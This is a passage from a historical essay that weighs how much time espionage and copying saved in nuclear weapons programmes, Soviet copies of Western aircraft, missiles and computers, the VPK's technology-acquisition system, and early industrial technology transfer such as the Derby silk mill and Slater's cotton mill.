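The stolen design may even have delayed the Soviets. This is uncertain, because the Americans had pursued the Super for eight years without a stolen design to mislead them, and Soviet physicists might have made the same mistake on their own. But the timing of the theft clearly mattered. Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946 and confessed in January 1950, shortly before the calculations that ruled out the Super. A spy at Los Alamos at the end of 1950 could have told Moscow to drop it about three years earlier than it did.

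Espionage also affected the leader's pace. Hirsch and Mathews say that Fuchs's exposure definitely influenced President Truman's decision, in March 1950, to order an all-out hydrogen bomb programme. If a discovered theft makes the leader hurry, the lag can grow even when the follower's catch-up time falls.

### Six first bombs

The table compares six programmes to build a first fission bomb. The starting dates come from a chapter MacKenzie wrote with Graham Spinardi in *Knowing Machines* (1996) and from Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. Pakistan's later dates come from Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009).

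| Country | Start | First test | Years taken | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Early British research, but no previous bomb to learn from |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen description of the American bomb, with no access to its builders |
| Britain | 1946 or 1947 | 1952 | 5 or 6 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1954 or 1955 | 1960 | 5 or 6 | Some scientists from the Manhattan Project, none of them weapon designers |
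| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and plant until 1960, but little about the bomb itself |
| Pakistan | 1972 or 1974 | 1998 (first weapon about 1990) | 16 to 18 to a weapon, 24 to 26 to a test | Stolen centrifuge designs, and a bomb design and uranium from China |

Hymans, a political scientist, counts the time from when a country's leaders decide to pursue the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the date when development began, which is a year later for Britain and France and about two years later for Pakistan. The French government, for example, committed itself to the bomb in 1954 and set up two weapons research centres in 1955.

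The ranking is the same on either list, but other reasonable dates would change it, so a difference of one or two years in the table means very little. Counting from Stalin's order of 1942 would give the Soviet Union seven years and move it from second place to fourth, behind Britain and France. Counting the United States from its first government committee on uranium, in 1939, would give it six years and make the Soviet programme, counted from 1945, the fastest. Britain would take twelve years if counted from its research of 1940. China would take only four if counted from 1960, when the Soviet advisers left, though by then they had trained many of its engineers.

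The most interesting comparison is between Britain and France. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. A 1946 law ended the collaboration, and the scientists had left the written records behind, as their agreement with the Americans required. But they compiled a working manual from memory, with particular help from Fuchs, who had in fact taken papers with him and whom nobody yet suspected. They hoped to copy the Nagasaki bomb without repeating the work at Los Alamos.

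Britain took five years to build its bomb, longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. In 1944 planners had expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people besides its industrial workers, over 1,000 of them on the weapon. The British scientists who had been at Los Alamos could list the parts of the bomb, but as a group they had not worked on every aspect of it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi describe their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy as sketchy. The British also changed the design twice, the first time for safety reasons, so the bomb they tested was no longer a copy.

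France took about as long, and MacKenzie and Spinardi found no sign that it copied anything. Britain might still have needed longer than five years without the scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, because the two countries' circumstances differed. France started eight years later, had run a civil atomic energy programme since 1945, and had seen Britain succeed, which undermined a belief in France that only a superpower could build a bomb. Britain was short of resources for making plutonium, and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff. Even so, the French example makes it hard to believe that the Los Alamos scientists saved Britain a great deal of time.

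Soviet help to China went mostly into materials and plant. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to give China a prototype bomb, then broke the promise. According to Kroenig, between 1958 and 1960 it supplied key components for plants to enrich uranium and extract plutonium, and trained Chinese technicians. The Soviet weapon designers sent to China gave away so little that their hosts remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak." They shredded their papers when they left in 1960, but the Chinese could still read some of them and found useful data. China tested its first bomb four years later, after an effort involving several hundred thousand people. Materials and plant had been the slowest part of the Soviet programme, so the Soviet help may have saved China more time than a stolen bomb design would have.

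Pakistan had the most outside help of the six and took the longest. American officials said that China had given it the detailed design of a successfully tested bomb, but Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master it. One official said that having a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try." Pakistan had a much weaker industrial base than the other five and probably sought more help for that reason, so its longer timeline doesn't show that the help slowed it down.

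### Why copying took so long

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, attribute much of this to tacit knowledge, which documents don't capture. Their evidence is that even countries with the documents and the nuclear material did not find a basic bomb straightforward to build. Khariton had to explain why he wanted as many as 70 people for the first Soviet weapons institute, yet he eventually needed many times that number. In each well-documented programme, the trouble came mainly from engineering and fabrication, and less from gaps in nuclear physics.

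They also interviewed American weapon designers, who insisted that even the best computer models could not replace judgement built up through years of designing and testing. Some of them had been fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to say so. But neither the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied that tacit knowledge mattered.

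Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, shows the effect of having documents without experience more clearly than any of the foreign cases. It opened in California in September 1952. Staff with the right clearances could read what Los Alamos had written, and they did not have to produce their own plutonium or uranium. However, few of them had ever designed a nuclear weapon, and friction between the laboratories made it hard to get help in person. Livermore's first two bombs failed embarrassingly in 1953, its first hydrogen bomb was a disappointment in 1954, and its first success came in March 1955, thirty months after it opened. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so its failures may reflect the difficulty of new designs more than the difficulty of copying.

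The first tests of foreign programmes all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept counts against a strong version of their argument. Tacit knowledge also seems to have mattered less for the step from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Three of the four countries that took this step after the United States did it faster than the Americans. China needed only three years, from 1964 to 1967, without Soviet advisers. The Americans had spent years unsure whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, a doubt that later programmes did not have.

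The length of a programme is also an unreliable measure of how hard the design was, as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out. All the foreign programmes had to produce nuclear material as well as design a weapon. A country can also save time by accepting a cruder weapon. They conceded in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. The tacit knowledge argument explains why documents saved less time than their recipients hoped, but it can't tell us how many months a particular set of documents saved.

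### Khan's centrifuges and the countries that built their own

The gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, allows a more direct comparison, because some countries stole the technology or bought it from thieves while others developed it alone. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to URENCO, an enrichment company owned by British, Dutch and German interests. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and was soon in charge of enrichment there. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the machine's spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

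Pakistan started from an unusually good position, with an insider as well as his documents. But it was still receiving enrichment technology and highly enriched uranium from China between 1981 and 1986, according to Kroenig, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully operational. Pakistan is thought to have assembled its first weapon in 1990, about fourteen years after Khan's return. Those years also include work on the bomb itself and any political delays, so they are at best an upper limit on how long the centrifuges took.

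Libya did much worse. It received enrichment technology and a weapon design through Khan's network from 1997, but gave up its programme in 2003 without building a bomb. It had been trying for 33 years, by Hymans' dating.

Many other countries seem to have acquired centrifuges without stealing anything. Kemp, a former State Department science adviser, examined the history of centrifuge development in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic machine without foreign assistance. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). He told MIT News (*3 Questions*) that the technology had once been a real barrier, but that the barrier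 gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering improved.

If Kemp is right, stolen designs would have saved a competent country little time by the late 1980s, because it could have developed its own centrifuge fairly quickly. They were also of little use to Libya, whose political and bureaucratic institutions held it back, according to Kemp. Pakistan may have gained more, because it had the scientists to use the designs and Khan took them while the technology was still a barrier for many countries. But there is no good estimate of how long Pakistan would have needed without the designs.

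Kemp's count is a limited guide to bomb programmes, because several of the countries that developed centrifuges independently, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Getting a centrifuge to work is also easier than keeping a whole plant of them running for months, and Hymans thinks the hardest part is getting large numbers of technical staff to do such work carefully enough.

Iraq's nuclear programme was slow partly because the country bought equipment without having enough people who could use it. Iraq had money, a relatively large technical workforce and great success in buying from Western companies, but after about fifteen years it still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended the programme in 1991. Some of the delay came from an Israeli air raid that destroyed its reactor in 1981, but MacKenzie and Spinardi report that a shortage of skilled staff held up both enrichment and weapon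 design.

Nuclear programmes have become slower over time, even though more knowledge has been available to them. Hymans counts seven that started before 1970, all of which succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when he was writing, and they had taken about 17 years on average. He blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists and undermined their professionalism. The two groups involved different countries, so the figures do not prove his explanation, but they suggest that the later programmes' main problem was not usually a lack of information.

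### Does outside help speed a programme up?

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argued in 2005 that countries receiving nuclear help would still struggle if they lacked the tacit knowledge that comes from long experience of a weapons programme. He later argued that help can even hold a programme back. This is plausible, because engineers who spend years trying to make an imported design work may learn less than they would have by developing a simpler one themselves, and the Soviet work on the Super shows that borrowed ideas can also be wrong. Showing that a particular country would have been faster alone is much harder, especially because the countries that ask for help tend to be the ones already in difficulty.

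Kroenig reached a more favourable result with a statistical study of 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He recorded which had received "sensitive" nuclear assistance, meaning help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with building plants to produce such material. He estimated how assistance changed the *hazard* of acquiring the bomb, which is roughly the chance that a country without one gets it in a given year. Assistance multiplied the hazard by about eight (an increase of 711 per cent). Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, which is the more relevant comparison here, it multiplied the hazard by a little over four (an increase of 338 per cent).

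Kroenig's figures cannot be turned into years saved. Quadrupling the yearly chance of getting the bomb would cut the average wait to about a quarter only if that chance stayed constant. It does not, since hardly any programme succeeds in its first few years, and many never succeed. The figures are also very uncertain. Only nine countries acquired the bomb in the period he studied, and only three of those, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. For countries with weapons programmes, his standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about 1.1 to about 17 times the normal yearly chance.

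Suppliers also choose whom they help, and may prefer countries that are determined to succeed. Kroenig tried to correct for this by comparing recipients with similar countries that had received no help, and the estimated effect grew. He could match countries on income, rivalries and alliances, but not on how badly their leaders wanted a bomb. In his case studies, he says Egypt failed because it could not get substantial help, yet his list of recipients includes Egypt, which had French assistance from 1980. Nine of the twelve countries on the list did not have the bomb by 2000.

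Kroenig's estimate, even if right, is of what willing suppliers can do. France built Israel a reactor and a plutonium plant, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French tests. A thief usually gets none of this help. Montgomery's argument applies better to documents and equipment that arrive without experienced people, while the larger effect Kroenig found comes from aid that often included them. The two positions therefore conflict less than they first appear to, and Kroenig's numbers probably overstate what theft alone would achieve.

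### The Cox Report and the damage assessment

When the argument over Chinese espionage arose in the 1990s, China already had nuclear weapons and wanted better ones. The Cox Report, published in May 1999 by a select committee of the US House of Representatives, claimed that China had stolen classified information on seven American thermonuclear warheads. It said that the thefts had enabled China to develop and test modern weapons sooner than it otherwise could have, and that China's design information was now on a par with that of the United States.

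The American intelligence agencies had published the findings of their own damage assessment a month earlier, which a panel led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah had reviewed. They agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern warheads, and that this had probably sped up its work by helping it avoid less promising approaches. But they did not know whether China had obtained any blueprints. They thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own work than to copy American weapons.

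The agencies also could not separate the effect of espionage from that of contacts with foreign scientists, published material and China's own research, and their published findings did not estimate how many years China saved. Their assessment is more useful than the Cox Report for judging the time saved, because it distinguishes obtaining information from using it. The agencies had not seen the espionage lead to any new weapon deployment or any apparent modernisation of China's deployed strategic forces.

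## Soviet copies of Western machines and Moscow's own count of the years saved

Copied machines are easier to date than nuclear secrets, because the original and the copy each have a known date of first flight, first delivery or entry into service. The Soviet Union copied Western machines throughout the Cold War. From the 1970s its officials also counted how much research foreign technology had saved them, and some of their records reached the West. The savings they counted are more impressive than those the dates show.

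| Soviet copy | Original | Soviet start | First working copy | Lag | What the Americans had by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 bomber | B-29, flew September 1942 | Aircraft landed 1944, order to copy June 1945 | May 1947 | 4 years 8 months | B-36 flying, B-47 jet bomber seven months away |
| K-13 missile | Sidewinder, in service 1956 | Autumn 1958 | About 1960 | About 4 years | Improved Sidewinders in development |
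| ES computers | IBM System/360, delivered from 1965 | 1967–69 | About 1972 | About 7 years | IBM System/370, delivered from 1971 |
| KR580IK80A microprocessor | Intel 8080, sold from 1974 | After 1974 | By 1979 | Up to 5 years | 16-bit Intel 8086, sold from 1978 |

### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Made in the USSR*, Stalin wanted a B-29 as the template for a heavy bomber that his factories could mass-produce within two years. In June 1945 he gave the job to Andrei Tupolev, whose design bureau took one aircraft apart, flew another and kept the third for reference.

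Tupolev's engineers could weigh and measure every part, but they had no drawings or instructions for making the parts. Sheet metal was an early problem because the B-29's aluminium skin was sized in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled sheet in millimetres. A sixteenth of an inch, for example, is 1.59 mm. Rounding every sheet up would have made the bomber too heavy, and rounding down would have made it too weak, so the engineers had to recalculate the strength of the structure and choose a metric thickness for each part. Rivets and wiring raised the same problem, and the engineers also had to match the alloys. The finished copy was somewhat heavier than the original.

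Hundreds of Soviet factories then had to learn to supply instruments, plastics, electric motors and radar that they had never made before. In 1946 the Soviet government tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brake assemblies, according to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, presumably because its own factories could not yet match them. The Soviets did not copy quite the whole bomber, though the CIA later wrote that they had copied it "in its entirety". The guns were Soviet, and so were the engines, which descended from an American design built under licence. Tupolev therefore did not have to copy the engine, one of the hardest parts of an aircraft to make.

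The first Tu-4 flew in May 1947, about 23 months after Stalin's order. Boeing had needed about 25 months from its prototype contract to the B-29's first flight, so the copy was hardly quicker than the original. As with the atomic bomb, though, the war-damaged Soviet Union might have taken much longer on its own. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* repeats the historians' verdict that the Soviets replicated the aircraft in two years, but this is true only of the first few machines. Air force units did not get the bomber in any numbers until about 1949, and the factories eventually built around 850.

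Tupolev already had a design for his own four-engined bomber but lacked the equipment to go inside it, and the order to copy the B-29 forced Soviet industry to produce that equipment. The copy, the Tu-4, therefore probably saved more time on instruments, radar and gun controls than on the airframe. The new supply industry outlasted the Tu-4, which was out of date almost as soon as it entered service. From 1950, Soviet-built jet fighters in Korea showed how vulnerable the B-29 had become.

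### The K-13 missile

The Sidewinder, a small missile that homes in on the heat of an aircraft's engine, went into American service in 1956. In September 1958 Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at Chinese fighters over the Taiwan Strait, and at least one failed to explode. China passed a captured missile to the Soviet Union, which had its copy, the K-13, in service about two years later. Some accounts say that Stig Wennerström, a Swedish air force officer who spied for Moscow, had also supplied documents. If he did, nobody can say how much each source sped up the Soviet work.

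The US Navy laboratory that invented the Sidewinder had worked on it for about a decade, so in this case copying was much faster than inventing. The missile had few moving parts and simple electronics. Most of the American effort had gone into finding such a simple design, which anyone could see by opening the missile. Soviet industry was already making its own guided missiles and had most of the skills it needed. A saving of several years is plausible, but it would be less than the difference between ten years and two, because Soviet designers would have learned from news of the air battle alone that a heat-seeking missile worked.

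### Computers and microchips

IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. In the late 1960s Soviet officials decided to build a range that followed its *architecture*, the set of instructions and conventions that programs rely on. The Soviet bloc developed the range jointly under the name ES, or Ryad, with East Germany contributing some of the machines. The engineers designed much of the circuitry themselves, so an ES computer was less of a physical copy than the Tu-4. The first models reached users in about 1972, some four years after the decision. This was slightly longer than the roughly three and a half years IBM took from settling its plan to making its first deliveries.

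The CIA's white paper of April 1982, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), says that following IBM's designs removed many of the risks of developing a new computer series and saved considerable manpower and time. Much of the saving was probably in software, because a compatible machine could run programs written for IBM's. But copying also meant keeping up with IBM's changes. In the mid-1970s the KGB had an order to obtain technical documents on three models of the System/370, including operating-system data no older than 1974, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), an update of the CIA's paper.

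Soviet engineers copied chips more closely. Most Soviet integrated circuits had a Western original, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and the copy of Intel's 8080A microprocessor kept most of the original's part number. Soviet weapons of the mid-1970s used copies of a family of Texas Instruments circuits that had been on sale for about ten years. The copies were good enough for many weapons and improved the weapons' quality.

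Each new generation of chips was harder to copy. An engineer had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they worked together and then master the steps for manufacturing the chip. In the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987), a panel of American scientists and industrialists thought reverse engineering was generally unproductive for dense chips, because success depends more on the factory than on anything visible in the device. Their best evidence was that American firms setting up plants in their own foreign subsidiaries needed great care and considerable time to duplicate a product, even with every process detail and all the equipment available.

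That is why Soviet buyers also sought the factory equipment. They acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western chip-making machinery between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, some of it through dummy companies. The CIA calculated that this equipment and know-how, "if combined", could meet all the Soviet military's needs for high-quality microelectronics. Combining them would be hard, because a chip plant needs machines that work together, spare parts, and people who can service the equipment. A buyer hiding behind a dummy company can't easily ask the manufacturer for help.

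Soviet electronics also benefited from two American engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, who had belonged to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring. They fled to the Soviet bloc and worked on its electronics for decades. Gus Weiss, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council, credits them in *The Farewell Dossier* with setting up the modern Soviet microelectronics industry. That probably overstates their role, but they had industrial experience that drawings could not have supplied.

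### Did copying keep the Soviet industry behind?

Many people have blamed the ES decision for the Soviet lag in computing. A country that only copies stays behind by as long as each copy takes, which for the first ES computers was about seven years. The Soviet Union also had capable designers, such as Sergei Lebedev, whose BESM-6 was advanced for the 1960s. He opposed copying IBM, and after the decision independent designs got less support.

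The National Academies panel partly agreed. It thought that relying on generally outdated Western equipment, and the way the Soviet Union organised its science, might have maintained or even widened the lag, particularly in computer science. It put the Soviet Union five to ten years behind in most technology with both civilian and military uses, and saw no sign that the gap was closing. Two years earlier, the Defense Department had claimed that the Soviets had narrowed the Western lead in nearly all key areas, especially microelectronics. The panel's view deserves more weight because it had reviewed the intelligence and had less to gain from raising alarm. Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser, wrote in 1994 that Soviet computers and microelectronics had been 15 years behind.

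However, the lag existed before the copies. Weiss puts it at more than a decade in about 1970, before any ES machine had reached a user. Copying can't have caused that gap, though it may have helped to prolong it.

The other explanation is central planning. Managers who missed their short-term production quotas faced penalties, so they often ignored orders to innovate. Secrecy also kept laboratories from learning from each other. The economist Philip Hanson writes in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* that a Soviet enterprise's domestic suppliers tended to deliver parts and machinery late and neglect quality, and that they were not responsible for repairs or spare parts. A computer depends on hundreds of components from such suppliers, so a good design, stolen or home-grown, would have faced the same problems.

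Two comparisons favour this explanation. Fujitsu and Hitachi in Japan also built computers compatible with IBM's, and Hitachi pleaded guilty in 1983 in a case over stolen IBM secrets, yet both stayed close to the front of the industry. Within the Soviet Union, the armed forces made heavy use of stolen technology and had first call on skilled people and materials. Many of their weapons in the field were as modern as Western ones, according to the National Academies panel. If copying by itself caused backwardness, the military should have been among the worst affected. (The comparison flatters the Soviet side a little, because Western weapons often contained older technology than Western shops were selling.)

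Planning therefore seems to explain more of the lag. Copying probably also did harm by tying the computer industry to IBM's timetable and weakening the designers who might have tried something else.

### The Tu-144: first in the air, first out of service

The Soviet Union first flew its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, on 31 December 1968, two months before the Anglo-French Concorde's first flight. But the Tu-144 carried passengers only from November 1977 to June 1978, on about 55 flights, while Concorde carried them from 1976 to 2003. Tupolev's bureau had built an impressive prototype but could not turn it into a reliable and affordable airliner. It had to redesign much of the aircraft for production, including the wing and the position of the engines. One production aircraft crashed at the Paris air show in 1973, and another on a test flight in May 1978, shortly before passenger flights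 ended.

Many people in the West nicknamed the Tu-144 "Concordski" and assumed that it was a copy of Concorde. The theft is well established. In 1965 French police arrested Sergei Pavlov, the head of Aeroflot's Paris office, who reportedly had Concorde documents on him, and they caught another Soviet agent in 1977. But the arrests don't show which parts of the Tu-144 came from the stolen papers, if any did. The resemblance is also weak evidence, because two teams designing an airliner to fly at twice the speed of sound face the same physical constraints. The CIA also inferred copying from resemblance in 1982, when it noted that the Soviet Il-86 looked much like the Boeing 747, although it conceded that the Il-86 was not an identical copy.

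Ingesson (2023), in *Innovators, Copycats, or Pragmatists?*, compared six Soviet military aircraft systems with their closest Western equivalents. He judged one to be a copy, three to be innovative, and two to be mixtures in which the designers may have copied some parts. The sample is small, but it is a reason for caution about treating a large espionage effort as proof that a country can't design things itself. Anything Tupolev learned from Concorde papers may have helped the Tu-144 prototype fly before Concorde, but it did not keep the aircraft in service.

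### How the VPK placed and graded its orders

Much of this collecting went through the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), which oversaw the development of all Soviet weapons. Its members included the ministers for most of the main defence industries. The Office of the Secretary of Defense describes in detail the system the VPK was running by the late 1970s, which worked something like a mail-order service for foreign technology.

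Design bureaus in twelve industries asked for documents or single pieces of equipment. The VPK turned their requests into a list of orders, each with a priority, a budget and one or more assigned collectors. An order might name the firm, and sometimes the person, that had the item. One order with the highest priority was for the memory of an American cruise missile's computer, because Soviet industry had trouble making a reliable one. Another, for a torpedo, had a budget of more than 1.25 million roubles. The main collectors were the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU) and the services of East European allies, but the trade ministry and scientific bodies also took orders.

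Once the material had arrived, the ministries reported what they had done with it. Their reports sorted the projects that had benefited into four groups:

- projects that had changed their technical approach
- new projects that the material had prompted
- projects that had reached a higher technical level
- projects that had skipped or shortened a stage of research

The ministries also estimated the roubles saved. The VPK added everything up in a yearly report to the country's leaders and sent copies to the headquarters of the collecting agencies.

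Only part of this was espionage. Of the roughly 100,000 documents that arrived each year, about 90 per cent were unclassified, although companies or governments restricted some of those. Anyone could buy many of the unrestricted ones from an American government clearing house, so any time they saved was not due to theft. But the Soviets credited the intelligence services and their allies with about 90 per cent of the most important material. Soviet projects used about half of the equipment and only a fifth of the documents.

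### The Farewell papers

The West learned most of this from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB colonel whose job was to evaluate the stolen technology. In the spring of 1981 he began passing documents to French intelligence, which called him Farewell (Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*). He photographed about 4,000 pages on the programme's goals, results and unfilled orders, and named more than 200 KGB officers who collected technology abroad. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him at a summit in Ottawa that July, and the papers then reached the CIA through Vice President Bush.

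In January 1982 Weiss proposed to the CIA's director that the United States use the list of unfilled orders to supply the KGB with goods that would pass inspection and later fail. By his account, faulty chips went into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines into a gas pipeline, and defective plans to chemical plants and a tractor factory. He may have overstated the success of his own idea. If his account is broadly right, some thefts delayed Soviet work, though a ministry that graded the goods on arrival would still have recorded time saved. Weiss also thought the plan would work even if the KGB discovered it, because Soviet engineers would then distrust everything they received.

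### What the white papers reported

The CIA's 1982 paper put the Soviet savings at hundreds of millions of dollars and "years in R&D development lead time", but gave no number of years. The 1985 update was far more detailed because it drew on the VPK's own reports. It counted more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year that benefited from Western technology in the early 1980s.

The main benefit for most of these projects, about 66 per cent, was a higher technical level rather than time saved, according to figures announced by Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Another 5 per cent were new and 2 per cent changed direction. The remaining 27 per cent, or about 1,350 projects a year, skipped or shortened a stage of research. This could save up to two years for projects that were already well advanced and up to five for those at an early stage.

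The best-documented case is a radar for Soviet fighters. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18's radar had saved their aviation and radar industries some five years of development and the equivalent of $55 million. Soviet designers adopted the American radar's methods of component design and signal processing. The documents probably also saved over a thousand man-years of labour, equivalent to about 200 people working for five years, but this would have brought the radar forward only if labour was the bottleneck.

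Across the whole programme, the savings do not seem to have brought weapons into service sooner. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that the time needed to field an advanced Soviet weapon "remains about the same." The Soviets had used the savings to build better weapons and start more projects. Weinberger told reporters that the material was advancing Soviet military programmes by several years. These statements can both be true, because if a weapon enters service on the same date but is as good as one that would otherwise have come three years later, the lag in quality has shrunk by three years. This kind of saving is much harder to check, because someone has to judge how good the weapon would have been without the theft.

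### Why both sides had reason to overstate

The intelligence services, design bureaus and ministries all stood to gain from a high figure in the VPK's count, and had little reason to report that an expensive document had been useless. The design bureaus had asked for the material, and a ministry that reported no benefit would have found it harder to justify its next orders.

Hanson, who saw some of the Soviet files in the mid-1980s, writes that the Soviet Union, like other late-developing countries, owed part of its growth to foreign technology. Legal purchases grew in importance after Stalin's death, so espionage was only one of several channels. He explains that enterprises asked for so many foreign machines because a purchase included in the plan came with the money to pay for it, so the enterprise did not bear the cost. He was writing about lawful imports, but design bureaus whose orders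 for stolen goods were paid for from a central fund were in much the same position. If so, the VPK's thousands of orders show mainly that ordering was free, and little about how much each one mattered.

The VPK's own figures also raise doubts about the profit. The twelve industries reported savings of about 1.4 billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. Over the same five years, the VPK reserved about half a billion roubles a year for purchases:

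reserved for purchases = 5 × 0.5 billion = 2.5 billion roubles

reported savings = 1.4 billion roubles

The VPK may have spent much less than it reserved, since it filled only about a third of its orders each year. The American analysts also thought the reported savings were conservative because they left out the cost of buildings and equipment, although Soviet managers generally inflated such numbers. Still, the programme was not obviously cheaper than doing the research at home. Its value must have come largely from saving time and improving quality, which are harder to measure than money.

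The American government had its own reason to prefer a high figure, because it was arguing for stricter export controls. In 1984 *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that "conservative estimates" given to Congress put Soviet savings in military research and development from technology transfer at far more than $100 billion. The VPK's 1.4 billion roubles come to a little over $2 billion at the exchange rate the Defense Department used for research. The larger estimate included lawful transfers and may have covered more years, but that would hardly explain a fiftyfold difference. The Pentagon also commissioned a study of Soviet savings, but the National Academies panel and the experts it consulted found the study's methods and conclusions unconvincing.

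The evidence did not fit the policy of export controls very well, because the panel concluded that espionage was the Soviets' most valuable channel, and such controls do little to stop spies. The panel also warned that the Farewell papers might contain exaggerations meant to please superiors. Estimates based on those papers differed on how often the collectors succeeded. The Defense Department reported that they filled about a third of orders each year, the panel put the share at half over five years, and Weiss wrote that the KGB's technology officers had met two-thirds to three-quarters of theirs. These figures may measure different things, but the range let people cite whichever rate suited their argument.

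The American figures can't independently confirm the Soviet ones, because the numbers in the 1985 paper came from the VPK and include any exaggeration in the originals. The five years claimed for the F-18 radar are therefore best read as an upper limit on the time documents could save in one well-chosen case, with a capable industry ready to use them.

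## Drawings without skilled people: early factories and seized German technology

The Soviet engineers who received papers on the F-18's radar already knew how to build radars. In several older cases, followers had drawings, machines or patents for years before they had anyone who could use them. Historians can often date both the arrival of the documents and the first success, which gives a rough idea of how long the missing skill delayed the followers. One of these cases was probably theft, and the others involved hiring, or seizure by the winners of a war.

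| Case | What the followers had | What they lacked | How they obtained the knowledge | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk mill, England | Printed engravings, from 1607 | Knowledge of a working mill | Probably theft, about 1717 | About 4 years from the visit to the mill |
| Cotton mill, United States | Machines, by 1786 | Experience of running them | Hiring, in breach of British law | About 1 year from the hiring to the mill |
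| Synthetic ammonia, United States | German patents | The catalyst and plant experience | Published patents and American experiments | Nearly 10 years |
| Organic chemicals, United States | German patents, some machinery | German staff | Seizure under American law | 6 to 9 years to the full effect on invention |
| German industry after 1945 | Reports and tons of documents | Practical know-how | Seizure by occupying powers, then hiring or force | No reliable figure |

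### The silk mill at Derby

"Throwing" silk means twisting the raw filaments into yarn strong enough to weave. Craftsmen in Bologna mechanised this work long before anyone in England did, and in 1607 Vittorio Zonca published engravings of a silk mill in a book of machines. More than a century later, John Lombe, from a family of English textile dealers, went to Italy. Between 1718 and 1721, he and his half-brother Thomas built a mill beside the River Derwent in Derby. It had five storeys, and a waterwheel seven metres high drove its three dozen large machines, according to the BBC's *Killed for spying*.

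Chaloner writes in *Sir Thomas Lombe (1685-1739) and the British Silk Industry* that the Lombes "penetrated the secrets" of closely guarded machines in Piedmont. History of Information's *Lombe's Silk Throwing Mill* says only that the mill was apparently the result of espionage.

The 114 years between the book and the mill were not necessarily all due to the missing skill, since publishing a book does not make anyone start building, and a factory on that scale also needed capital and a market. The four years from Lombe's visit to the finished mill are a better measure of catch-up time, but they are probably too short. Lombe had earlier worked for Thomas Cotchett, a retired solicitor who had already set up a silk mill on an island in the Derwent, according to Revolutionary Players' *Thomas Lombe (1685–1739)*. He therefore already knew something about the business when he went to Italy, and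 the four years leave out the time he had spent learning it.

Even after England had a working mill, the skill to build one was not common. Chaloner quotes an early writer who doubted "whether all the Men now living in the Kingdom could make such another" if fire destroyed it. The writer was asking for public money to build three or four more mills on the Derby model, so he had a reason to exaggerate the danger, but he must also have thought the mill could be copied. Epstein, an economic historian, claims more generally that nearly all technical knowledge before the industrial age had to be "transferred in the flesh", because craftsmen had learned it by experience.

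### Slater's cotton mill and the British workers in France

Americans had a similar problem with cotton. They could not spin it strong enough for the lengthwise threads on a hand loom without English inventor Richard Arkwright's machines. By 1786 the Scottish brothers Thomas and Alexander Barr had built a carding machine and a spinning frame of Arkwright's design with a subsidy from Massachusetts. EBSCO's *Slater's Spinning Mill* reports that most of these early machines never did productive work and ended up on display as models for other builders. Moses Brown, a Quaker in Providence, Rhode Island, also had spinning equipment that would not work, according to American Heritage's *Technology Transfer*.

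Other Americans tried to smuggle machines out of England in pieces, packed in boxes labelled as glassware or farm tools. British agents and the navy stopped almost all of them, according to another American Heritage article. Britain also banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, while American states offered them cash bonuses to come. Samuel Slater, who had just finished his apprenticeship, sailed in September 1789 posing as a farm labourer. He had memorised the machinery and carried no papers except his indenture.

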